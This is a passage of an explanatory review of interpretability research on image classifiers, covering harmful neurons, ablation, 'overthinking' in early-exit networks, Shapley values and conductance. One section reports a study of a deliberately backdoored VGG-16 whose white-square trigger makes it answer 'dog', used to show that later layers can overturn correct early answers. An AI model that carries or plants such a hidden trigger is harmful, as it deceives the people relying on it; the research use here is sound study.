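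In *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) tried to separate helpful neurons from harmful ones in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They studied the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, one class at a time.

They first ranked the neurons by how consistently each responded to pictures of the class, using the arrangement of high values in the neuron's map. For each picture, they went through the positions in the map from the highest activation to the lowest. They treated each position as a link between two points, one numbered by its row and the other by its column, and recorded the step at which the links first formed a loop with a hole in it. A neuron that detects the same features in the same arrangement should reach this step at about the same time in every picture. They measured the variation with an entropy:

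H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

where P(x) is the share of pictures in which the hole first appears at step x. If it always appears at the same step, H is 0. If it is equally likely to appear at any of ten steps, H is about 2.3 with natural logarithms. Neurons with low entropy rank near the top, although Zhao and Zhang also check that the neuron responds to enough of the pictures, since one that rarely responds could have a low entropy for that reason alone.

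To sort the neurons into groups, they started with the whole layer off and switched the neurons on one at a time, from the top of the ranking down. They followed the network's accuracy on training and test pictures of the class, and described four groups:

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Core | improve | improve |
| Overfitted | improve | get worse |
| Generalising | don't improve | improve |
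| Confusing | don't improve | don't improve |

In a pretrained VGG-16, the top 18 neurons, or 3.5% of the layer, were enough to reach peak accuracy on the class. This peak was higher than the full network's accuracy, and accuracy fell gradually as more neurons were turned on. A second version, which Zhao and Zhang trained themselves, needed 60 core neurons, though the first 20 accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. They give counts only for core neurons and show the other groups as shaded areas on a graph.

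They also trained two versions that badly overfitted, meaning that they learned their training pictures much better than the general pattern. One scored 77% on training pictures of the class and 22% on test pictures, and the other scored 95% and 10%. In both, accuracy on test pictures fell sharply once neurons outside the core came on, while accuracy on training pictures kept rising. One would expect this if those neurons detected accidental details of the training pictures.

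Zhao and Zhang also started with the full layer and removed the lowest-ranked neurons first. With 96% of the layer gone, accuracy on test pictures of one class had risen from 54% to 100%. When they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, accuracy fell to zero after about 38 removals. The loss kept rising, to 12.32, compared with 8.71 when the entire layer was off. For this class, the remaining neurons were worse than none, presumably because they supported other labels.

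A score of 100% on one class doesn't show that a network recognises that class well, since a network that labels every picture a partridge also gets every partridge right. Zhao and Zhang therefore repeated the experiment on all 1,000 classes with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising the class and rejecting everything else. Average balanced accuracy rose from 75.9% to 94.5%. Their description suggests that they used the test results to choose how many neurons to remove, and if so, part of that gain may be luck. The average also covers 1,000 altered networks, each with different neurons removed to improve recognition of one class. The full network has to recognise all the classes, and Zhao and Zhang point out that a neuron that is confusing for one class may be core for another.

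A neuron counts as overfitted if accuracy on test pictures falls when it is added to the neurons ranked above it. The same neuron might have helped if added earlier, or made no difference if added last, so the four groups don't show what would happen if an experimenter removed a single neuron from the full layer. Averaging a neuron's effect over every possible order, as Shapley values do, would remove this dependence on order, and a neuron that did harm on average would have a negative value.

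### Which gains are real?

Removing a single neuron has sometimes improved recognition, but these gains are weak evidence that the neuron was doing harm. Zhou and colleagues looked at the classes that had gained slightly in their experiment, found no meaningful pattern, and did not show these classes in detail.

They had good reason to be cautious. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 pictures per class, so one extra right answer raises class accuracy by 2 points. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 neurons, which gives 256,000 pairings of a neuron with one of the 1,000 classes. Suppose that in one pairing in a hundred, removing the neuron changes five borderline answers, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. All five will go from wrong to right one time in 32. About 80 of the 2,560 affected pairings would therefore show a gain of 10 points, even if no neuron tended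 to make recognition worse.

Each of those 80 gains would be real on the 50 pictures used to find it, but the average gain would be about zero on 50 new pictures of the same classes. If a neuron consistently worsens recognition of a class, the gain should also appear on the new pictures.

Harm from a neuron is easier to find on single pictures. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with one that computes each class score from only about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 neurons. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.03% to 72.24%. For more than 30% of the altered network's mistakes, setting one neuron to zero corrected the answer.

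That shows how often a wrong answer depends on one neuron, but finding the neuron requires knowing the right answer. Switching it off permanently might cause more mistakes than it corrects. The replacement layer also makes the network depend more on each neuron. Removing the ten most heavily weighted neurons for each class left the altered network with 10.84% accuracy and the original with 55.22%. Switching off one neuron may therefore correct a much smaller share of mistakes in an ordinary ResNet-50.

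*What Do Neurons Listen To?* reports an experiment on sound rather than images, in which switching off the neurons shared by classical music and jazz also improved recognition of country and pop.

A sound test for a harmful neuron would choose the neuron and the class on one set of pictures and measure the gain on another. Bau and colleagues took this precaution with ski resorts. Splitting ImageNet's 50 test pictures per class in half would leave 25 to confirm a gain. Each picture would change class accuracy by 4 percentage points, so a small effect would require more pictures. The test should also count corrected and spoilt answers separately, since class accuracy shows only the difference between them. It would also help to repeat the search, and the check on fresh pictures, with random neurons or random blends of neurons. If removing these produces gains just as large, the effect probably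 comes from disturbing the network rather than from what the chosen neuron detects.

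## Can later layers spoil an answer that earlier layers had right?

Switching off a neuron can reveal that it was causing a mistake. The same test rarely works for a layer, because an ordinary network such as VGG does no better than guessing once a layer is missing. Researchers have therefore attached small classifiers to the middle layers, and have found many pictures that an early classifier labels correctly but the full network gets wrong. However, some of those early answers may be lucky guesses, and others may rest on information that the network never uses.

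### Less information, but easier to read

Later layers can't add information about the picture, and the same limit applies to its label:

I(label; layer k+1) ≤ I(label; layer k)

where I is measured in bits. (With skip connections, we have to count whatever they carry past a layer as part of its output.) With two equally common labels, a picture holds at most one bit. A layer can make that bit easier to read, but a step that does so for most pictures may destroy it in a few.

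Suppose there are 50 cars and 50 buses, and layer k computes one number for each, before any rectifier. The number, x, is the brightness of a strip along the vehicle's side minus the brightness of the paint around it. The next layer keeps only the size of the contrast:

s = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A simple classifier compares one number with one cut-off. The best rule for x is to answer "bus" if x is below −1, and the best rule for s is to answer "bus" if s is above 1.

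| Pictures | Number | x | s | Answer from x | Answer from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses with dark windows | 30 | −3 | 3 | bus, right | bus, right |
| Buses with lit windows | 20 | 2 | 2 | car, wrong | bus, right |
| Plain cars | 45 | 0 | 0 | car, right | car, right |
| Dark cars with a white stripe | 5 | 3 | 3 | car, right | bus, wrong |

The simple classifier gets 80 pictures right from x and 95 from s. But the information about the label falls from 1 bit in x to 0.79 in s, because the five striped cars now have the same value as thirty of the buses, and no later layer can separate them again. A classifier with three cut-offs, which answered "bus" below −1 and between 1 and 2.5, would get all 100 right from x, so the extra layer would only make it less accurate.

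Whether a layer helps depends on what uses its output. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which holds plenty of information that a reader with limited computing power can't use until somebody decrypts it. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) applies a similar idea to linear probes, whose estimates of the information can rise from layer to layer while the true amount falls. The rise is smaller with more powerful probes.

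Real networks do discard a lot of information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested how well a layer's input could be reconstructed from its output, with 1 being a perfect score. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and five other networks scored close to 1 at the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last. MobileNetV2 fell only to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0 rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer. These scores cover everything in the input, most of which may have no bearing on the label, so they don't measure how often a network discards something it needed.

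### Six classifiers inside one network

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, looked directly for cases where later layers spoil a correct answer. They used four kinds of convolutional network (VGG-16, ResNet-56, a wider ResNet and MobileNet) and three sets of small pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet). They attached six internal classifiers to each network, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. Each classifier pools each large map down to 4 by 4 numbers and computes one weighted sum per label. Without the pooling, the added weights would have made some networks about 18 times as large.

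They trained the classifiers in two ways. In the first, they froze a finished network and trained only the internal classifiers, for 25 passes through the training pictures. This leaves the network's own answers unchanged, so it can show what was readable inside an ordinary network before the network made a mistake. In the second, they trained the network and the classifiers together from the start. This usually gave better internal classifiers, but it also changed the layers that the classifiers were reading.

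In the main example, a frozen VGG-16 labelled 59% of Tiny ImageNet's test pictures correctly. The first internal classifier was right on 24%. On 75% of the pictures, at least one of the seven classifiers (six internal ones and the network's own) was right.

Kaya and colleagues use the term "overthinking" for when a network keeps computing after an internal classifier already has the right answer. This is *wasteful* because the later computation isn't needed. If this VGG-16 could stop at the first right answer, it would need 43% less computation on average. Overthinking is also *destructive* when the right answer has turned into a wrong one by the end. VGG-16 got 41% of the pictures wrong, and an earlier classifier had been right for 39% of those mistakes, or 16% of all the pictures. Across their experiments, this share of the mistakes reached about half. The share of pictures that at least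 one classifier got right was higher than the network's own accuracy by 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet.

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022) points out that stopping at the first right answer is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Kaya and colleagues instead stopped once a classifier gave some label a high enough probability, a method known as early exit. If none of the seven classifiers was confident enough, they took the most confident answer.

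With joint training and early exit, VGG-16 scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 using at most half the computation of the original, which scored 93.1%. The largest gain in accuracy was for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, from 58.6% to 63.4%, a relative increase of 8%. But one internal classifier in the jointly trained network scored 63.1% on its own, so nearly all of that gain came from the new training rather than from recovering correct early answers. In the frozen VGG-16, early exit raised accuracy by 1.8 points, to 60.4%, compared with a supposed loss of 16 points.

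### How often would one of six guesses be right?

A student who sat the same multiple-choice test seven times, and claimed to know every question answered correctly at least once, would get a flattering score. The 75% figure has the same problem. If each of n classifiers has a chance p of being right about a picture, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

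At least one of VGG-16's six internal classifiers is right for 39% of the pictures that the network finally gets wrong. If each classifier guessed blindly among 200 labels, it would have a 0.5% chance of being right, and at least one would be right for about 3% of these pictures. But the classifiers aren't blind. Suppose each can narrow a picture down to about a dozen plausible labels, and accidents of training decide which one it picks. Each then has about an 8% chance of being right, and at least one of the six is right 39% of the time. With five plausible labels, the figure would be 74%.

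The results for the separate classifiers fit this rough model too:

| Internal classifier | First right answer on a picture the network gets wrong (% of all pictures) | Expected if p = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.2 |

The fit doesn't prove that the early answers were luck. Classifiers that share layers tend to make the same mistakes, so they aren't independent. Each right answer may also rest on real evidence in the picture, and counting right answers can't show whether it does.

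The count also leaves out the pictures that the first internal classifier got wrong and the network finally got right. The first classifier was right on 24% of the pictures, including 3% that the network finally got wrong, so both were right on about 21%. The network was right on 59%, so it corrected the first classifier on about 38%, or roughly a dozen corrections for each right answer lost.

Comparing separately trained networks gives a rough idea of how often an extra guess would correct a wrong answer even if later layers spoiled nothing. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different schedules. Of the 10,000 test pictures, one network correctly labelled 172 that the baseline got wrong, so a single extra guess recovered 1.7 percentage points. Kaya and colleagues' 4 points on the same dataset came from six extra guesses. The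 networks differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it makes the 4 points look unsurprising.

### Tests that allow only one answer

Comparing a single internal classifier with the final one removes the advantage of extra guesses. When the networks were frozen and tested on Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16's best internal classifier scored 59.3%, against 58.6% for the network itself, a net gain of about 70 pictures in 10,000. In the other three networks, every internal classifier was less accurate than the final one. So on average the later layers helped or made little difference, even if they spoiled some answers.

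Early exit also gives one answer per picture, and it doesn't use the true label. For frozen networks, its best result ranged from 0.2 points below the original network's accuracy to 2.7 points above it. The gains show that the early answers contain useful information, but they could occur without any layer spoiling a correct answer, because combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy.

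The confidence of the early answers supports the sceptic's view. When a right answer later turned wrong, the internal classifier had given it an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other right answers. One might expect a probability of 0.3 when several labels are still plausible.

Kaya and colleagues explain the reversals differently. They found 46 pictures that only the first internal classifier got right, and suggest that it recognised the prominent object while later layers picked up irrelevant details. In one picture, a heat map of the influential regions suggests that the first classifier relied on the overall shape of a banana, while the final one relied on its exposed top and mistook it for ice cream. That explanation is plausible for this picture, but all seven classifiers failed on about 2,500 others. The first was therefore right on only 1.8% of the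 pictures that the other six got wrong, about as often as if it had picked at random from 55 plausible labels.

Their most convincing test is a deliberately sabotaged network. They used a VGG-16 with a backdoor, meaning that its training had taught it to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner. Without the square it was right on 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With the square, accuracy changed like this:

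| Classifier | Accuracy with the white square |
|---|---|
| Internal classifier 4 | 87% |
| Internal classifier 5 | 76% |
| Internal classifier 6 | 38% |
| The network's own answer | 12% |

Guessing among ten labels can't produce 87%, and the comparison uses one answer at a time. Early exit raised accuracy on these pictures from 12% to 84%. Later layers can overturn a right answer that was easy to read earlier, at least when someone has trained them to. The test doesn't show how often this happens in networks that nobody has sabotaged.

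A second objection is that an internal classifier might find evidence that the rest of the network ignores. Alain and Bengio point out that only the last layer has to be easy for a linear classifier to read, and that any such readability in the middle layers is a by-product. The backdoored network labels ordinary pictures correctly using the same layers, so its later layers can probably use the evidence that classifier 4 reads. Nothing comparable supports the claim about the banana. To show that the network had used the banana's shape, researchers would have to alter the evidence of that shape in the middle layer and see the final scores change.

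### Networks built for early exits

Newer work often uses networks designed from the start to answer at several depths, called exits. One is the multi-scale dense network (MSDNet), a convolutional network that keeps both fine and coarse maps at every layer. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-100 in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*. Average accuracy rose at every exit, but about 30% of the test pictures went from a right answer to a wrong one at some later exit. For about a quarter, the probability of the true label fell by at least 0.5.

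The 30% includes pictures that the network later got right again, so it isn't the share that ended up wrong. One picture's true label had a probability of about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last. Since layers can't create information, the network must still have held evidence for the label at the fourth exit. A correct answer can therefore turn wrong at a later exit without any layer having destroyed the evidence, which may still be there in a form that the exit's classifier can't use well.

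*Explaining overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense networks*, a master's thesis (Voorhout, 2022), used MSDNet to test the idea that later classifiers go wrong because they detect complex features over larger patches of the image. MSDNet's early classifiers also have coarse maps that cover large patches, yet its later classifiers still get some images wrong that earlier ones got right. Voorhout found no general connection between the kind of image and which classifier gets it right, and proposes randomness in training as the cause. This supports the sceptical reading, although not finding a connection doesn't prove there is none. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) still repeats the older account, in which noise in the deeper layers corrupts a correct prediction.

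Some reversals can be predicted well enough to be useful. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, note that most early-exit networks improve with depth on average but not on every picture. They trained a small extra network at each exit to estimate whether to stop, which they define as correct when the current answer is right or when no later exit will be right either. In a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, with three quarters of the full computation, this raised accuracy from 65.66% to 66.23%. Giving the extra networks the earlier exits' predictions raised it to 67.03%. A network's earlier answers therefore help in judging which answer to trust, but using them added less than one percentage point here and didn't help at the smallest computation budget.

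Stronger evidence for middle layers comes from pictures unlike the training set. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on middle layers often do substantially better on such pictures than those trained on the layer just before the output. This held across several datasets and network designs, in some cases even when the researchers had only ordinary training pictures. Each comparison is between single classifiers, so extra guesses can't explain the difference if researchers choose the middle layer using separate pictures. Middle layers probably do better because the last layers depend more on coincidences in the training set, such as water behind ducks.

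*Vertical Fusion* (2026) measured, in vision transformers, the share of the last layer's mistakes that at least one middle layer gets right. This share was higher where the right answers were spread over more layers, with a correlation of 0.87, but independent guessers would produce the same pattern. According to a summary of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026), which followed ResNets and other networks on ImageNet, predictions change sharply in the last group of blocks, and stopping once an answer looks stable gains almost nothing. Kaya and colleagues' large savings may depend partly on their small images and fewer labels.

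*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a ResNet can label every training picture correctly by a fixed exit, however many layers follow. The extra layers are then unnecessary for those pictures, but the proof does not cover new pictures, where the reversals that matter in practice occur.

### When later layers overrule a neuron

In the example of the striped cars, a neuron that outputs x gives evidence for the right label at its own layer and for the wrong label one layer later. Measured from x, the car score leads the bus score by x + 1. Measured from s, it leads by 1 − s. These are the leads for a striped car:

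| Neuron | Car's lead at the neuron's own layer | Car's lead at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| On (x = 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Off (x = 0) | 1 | 1 |

The neuron adds 3 to the right label's lead at its own layer but subtracts 3 at the next. Someone who read the neuron's layer with an internal classifier would conclude that the neuron helps. But switching it off corrects the final answer, so it hurts by the definition used for ablation.

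Later layers may also outweigh a neuron's evidence without erasing it. Suppose an early neuron detects a banana's curve and raises the final "banana" score by 2, but later neurons still put "ice cream" ahead by 3. Turning the early neuron off would widen that lead to 5. The network's answer is wrong in both cases, so measuring accuracy doesn't show that the neuron supported the right label.

This is one reason class selectivity, which describes a neuron's response at its own layer, is a poor guide to the damage from removing the neuron. Tzach and colleagues' clusters for filters in earlier layers are a poor guide for the same reason.

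The layer at which an experimenter intervenes also matters. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tested a learned correction meant to undo the effect of a visual cue on an image classifier, applying it at one layer at a time. In a vision transformer tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the best layer for the correction came before a point the paper calls "lock-in" in 91.0% of cases. Corrections tended to be less effective after that point.

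An experimenter can test whether later layers overrode a neuron by switching it off and recording how the class scores change, both in an internal classifier at the neuron's layer and in the network's final output. If the correct label's score falls in the internal classifier but rises in the final output, later layers reversed the neuron's effect. If the score falls in both, but the final answer was already wrong with the neuron on, other evidence outweighed the neuron's.

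## How can credit be divided among neurons that work together?

The network still recognises the long yellow bus if we remove either the length detector, L, or the yellow detector, Y, but not if we remove both. Several methods try to divide the credit in such cases, and they can give the same neuron very different shares.

### Why single removals don't add up

The *interaction* of two neurons is the gap between what their single removals predict and what happens when both are off:

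interaction = (drop without i) + (drop without j) − (drop without both)

A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a tie scores 0. The interaction between L and Y on image 3 is then 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses an equivalent definition for a model's input features: the result with both features, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither.

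An interaction can also be positive. Suppose a short bus has some yellow paint (W = 1, L = 0.4, Y = 0.6). The bus score is 2.4 and the car score is 2, so the answer is right. Removing L or Y alone makes it wrong, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robot-control models, interprets a positive interaction as a sign that two parts complement each other, and a negative one as a sign of redundancy or suppression. Image 2 is a case of suppression. Removing W corrects the answer, but removing W and L together doesn't, because that also removes L's evidence for "bus".

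Whether neurons interact depends on what we measure. On image 3, removing L and Y together lowers the bus score by exactly the sum of their single effects, so they don't interact in the score. The interaction appears only when the network picks the higher of two scores. In a deeper network, the effects on the score don't sum this way either, because there are rectifiers and pooling between the neurons and the score.

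Some of the clearest measurements come from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eleven components that help a model choose the right name in a sentence. The effects of removing each one alone added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together had an effect of 1.30. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) kept a group of six neurons on while switching off most others in the same layers. When any one of the six was also switched off, the model's predictions differed from the intact model's by only 0.06 to 0.07 on a standard measure. The difference was 0.65 with one particular pair off, and 2.20 with a third neuron off as well.

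Most groups may be much closer to additive. For a random group of the same size as the eleven components, the effect of removing all the members together was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) also reports that the effect of removing components from a large vision model can be predicted accurately by giving each component one fixed score and adding up the scores. Its authors had no theoretical reason to expect this. Adding scores could work well on average and still fail for the few groups whose members compensate for each other's removal.

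### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. Start with every neuron off, switch them on one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of neurons that doesn't include i. v(S) is the result with only the neurons in S on, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and n is the total number of neurons. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i.

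Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to whole convolutional networks. They justify the formula by showing that it is the only one that meets these conditions:

- The shares add up to the full network's result (minus the result with everything off, if that isn't zero).
- A neuron that never changes the result, whichever others are on, gets nothing.
- Two neurons that always make the same difference get the same share.
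- If the result is a sum, such as right answers on two images, each neuron's share is the sum of its shares for the parts.

On image 2, the short bus, the network answers correctly only if L is on and W is off. These are the six orders:

| Order | Credit to W | Credit to L | Credit to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, L, Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Y, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, W, Y | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| L, Y, W | −1 | 1 | 0 |
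| Y, W, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, L, W | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | −½ | ½ | 0 |

Adding W does harm only if L is already on, because without L the answer is wrong anyway. On image 3, whichever of L and Y is added first gets all the credit, and each comes first in three of the six orders. On image 1, the car, the answer is right whenever W is on, so W gets all the credit.

| Image | W | L | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
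| 1: car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: short bus | −½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3: long yellow bus | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The averages add up to the network's overall accuracy of two thirds. Removing any one neuron leaves that accuracy unchanged, so single removals would give all three a score of zero.

### Scoring 17,216 filters

Three neurons have eight possible combinations. Inception-v3, the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its last layer, so the number of combinations has more than 5,000 digits. The researchers used three shortcuts to make the calculation possible.

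They sampled random orders instead of trying them all, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average. For each order, they started from the full network and removed filters until accuracy fell below a threshold, then assumed that the remaining filters in that order would contribute nothing. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it, so this saved roughly nine tenths of the work. Because they wanted only the 100 most important filters, they also kept a range of plausible values for each filter and stopped sampling it once its range lay clearly above or below the cut-off. On a smaller network, that cut the computation by a factor of about 11. For Inception-v3, the calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 cores each.

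The early stopping also affects how to read the scores. A filter is equally likely to come anywhere in a random order, so about nine times in ten it is removed from a network that has already stopped working, and its contribution is then close to zero. The differences between filters' scores therefore come almost entirely from their effects in networks that have lost up to a tenth of their filters.

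Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the top 100 filters are in the early layers, where the top ones respond to things like vertical stripes or white areas. Removing these filters disrupts every later layer, so a filter can have a high value without recognising any object.

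Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that matter to one class by scoring each filter's contribution to accuracy on that class. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-scoring filters for "zebra" or "police van" badly damaged recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. For the four classes they show, this did more damage than removing the filters with the largest weights, the strongest responses or the largest effect when removed alone. They had only 25 pictures per class for scoring and 25 for testing.

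### What the negative scores revealed

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters with negative values, like W's on the short bus. They used SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, trained to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. They scored the filters by accuracy on another set of faces, balanced by gender and race, and removed those with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

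They chose the filters on half of the balanced set and tested on the other half, so a lucky choice of filters can't explain the gain. This is better evidence of harmful neurons than the small gains in class accuracy that Zhou and colleagues noticed when they removed single neurons. But because the filters were removed as a group, the result doesn't show that removing any one of them would help. Removing the same filters also slightly lowered accuracy on the celebrity photographs.

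Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found negative values in small networks without convolutions that were trained to recognise handwritten digits. When they trained the networks without a penalty on large weights, some neurons improved recognition of certain digits and worsened recognition of others. Credit was more concentrated in networks trained with the penalty. Removing the 40 highest-scoring of 200 neurons reduced those networks to guessing, but left networks trained without the penalty at 50% accuracy.

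Filters can rank quite differently when they are credited for a different result. Ghorbani and Zou rescored Inception-v3's filters by their contribution to how easily an attacker could fool the network with tiny changes to the pictures, minus its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were removed could still have designed a new attack.

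### Following the gradient through a neuron

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced, divides up a class score without switching anything off. It starts from a baseline picture, usually all black, and turns it gradually into the real picture. At each small step it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient, and it adds up the products. In the limit of very small steps,

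conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (∂y/∂α) dα

where F is the class score, y is the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote it as a longer sum over pixels, which Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed to be equivalent to this form. A filter's conductance is the sum over all the positions in its map.

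Adding up a neuron's effect in small steps matters when that effect levels off. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, and the score equals the activation until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If the activation rises in ten steps of 0.2, the first five each add 0.2 to the score and the last five add nothing, so the conductance is 1, the whole score. Multiplying the final activation by the final gradient gives 2 × 0 = 0, as if the neuron had contributed nothing.

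Within one layer, the conductances add up to the difference between the scores on the picture and the baseline. In the car and bus example, the scores are weighted sums, so conductance is weight times activation. If W, L and Y are all zero on a black picture, they get 1, 2 and 1.2 of the 4.2 points in the bus score on image 3. Shapley values for the bus score would be the same. W gets 1 here but 0 in the earlier table because that table divides credit for a right answer, and W's contribution to the score never changes whether the answer is right.

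Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on InceptionV1 by removing the filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 ImageNet pictures. Removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the network's answer, and only three pictures required removing more than ten. When they chose filters using another measure, which ignores how far activations change, removing the top ten changed the answer on only five pictures.

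Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared conductance with the drop in score when they removed filters one at a time. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for activation alone and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They say the test unfairly favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. That is reasonable, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is the better measure.

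Another test also supports conductance. For each of four groups of five classes, a simple classifier was trained on only the filters with the highest conductance. With five filters, it was right on 69% of new pictures, compared with 57% when filters were chosen by activation times gradient and 47% when they were chosen by activation. Guessing would score 20%. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and activation times gradient shrank to about three points.

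Ghorbani and Zou report that reducing Inception-v3 to guessing took the removal of about 30 filters chosen by Shapley value, or twice as many chosen by conductance. This difference is unsurprising, because they calculated Shapley values from the network's accuracy after filters were removed, which is also what the test measures, whereas conductance divides up a class score.

### The share depends on what "absent" means

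Both methods compare a neuron with a case where it counts as absent, and researchers have to choose that case. For conductance, they do so by choosing a baseline picture. Suppose a neuron detects the dark windows of a bus. It may already be fully active on a black baseline, and since the windows stay dark as the rest of the picture brightens, its activation hardly changes and it gets almost no credit. The same neuron could get a lot of credit with a white baseline.

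For Shapley values, the decision is what replaces a missing neuron. The tables above use zero. Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's average output, to keep the signals in the damaged network at their usual level. In the car and bus example, the averages are 1 for W, 0.53 for L and 0.4 for Y. Replacing W with its average changes nothing, so its share is now 0 on every image. On image 1 the whole credit moves to L:

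| Neurons at their real values on image 1 | Car score | Bus score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.47 | bus, wrong |
| Y | 2 | 2.07 | bus, wrong |
| L | 2 | 1.8 | car, right |
| L and Y | 2 | 1.4 | car, right |

Replacing the neurons' outputs with zeros leads to the conclusion that the network recognises the car because it has wheels, while replacing them with averages leads to the conclusion that it recognises the car because the car is short. Both conclusions are true of the same three neurons and the same picture, and neither replacement is the correct one.

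Shares that add up correctly for a whole layer can also be wrong for part of it. In a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations and compared the change in the score with the sum of those neurons' conductances. The two are equal by definition when the whole layer is reset, but not necessarily when only some of its neurons are. DeepLIFT, a faster method, had a much smaller error than conductance in the second convolutional layer (146 against 256), but only a slightly smaller one in the first.

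### Counting the same signal twice

Conductances add up to the whole score within any single layer, so adding them across ten layers would give ten times the score. For the upright car and the car detector from InceptionV1, with the invented weights used earlier, if the detector's output is the car score, the windows, body and wheels each have a share of 1, for a score of 3. In the next layer, the car detector has a share of 3. Adding both layers gives 6, twice the actual score, because the detector's 3 is made up of the same signals as the 3 below it.

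Neuron Shapley avoids this by dividing one total among filters from every layer at once. The three lower neurons then get ½ each and the car detector gets 1½, down from 3 when it was the only neuron included. A neuron's share therefore depends on which other neurons the experimenter includes.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the score among whole routes from input to output. Each route counts once, so the routes' contributions add up exactly to the change in the score from the baseline. A neuron's conductance is the sum over the routes that pass through it, and a channel's total is the contribution that Melander and colleagues measure. In the car example, three routes pass through the detector, each worth 1. Every route passes through two neurons, so adding up the neurons' conductances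 counts each route twice.

The method also shows that a neuron can have strong routes to a score but little total effect on it. Liu and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network without convolutions and picked a first-layer neuron that was active on pictures of a 3 but added almost nothing to the score for "3". Its 16,384 routes to that score included strong positive and negative ones that almost cancelled. These were about as strong as the routes in cases where the neuron had a large effect. In a small convolutional model of a mouse's retina, the routes through a single channel also included both positive and negative ones.

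There are far too many routes to list, but Liu and colleagues' search finds the strongest ones without checking the rest. It worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ routes, but that network had only 128 neurons per layer and no convolutions, so it was much simpler than a large image classifier.

### Measuring interactions in image networks

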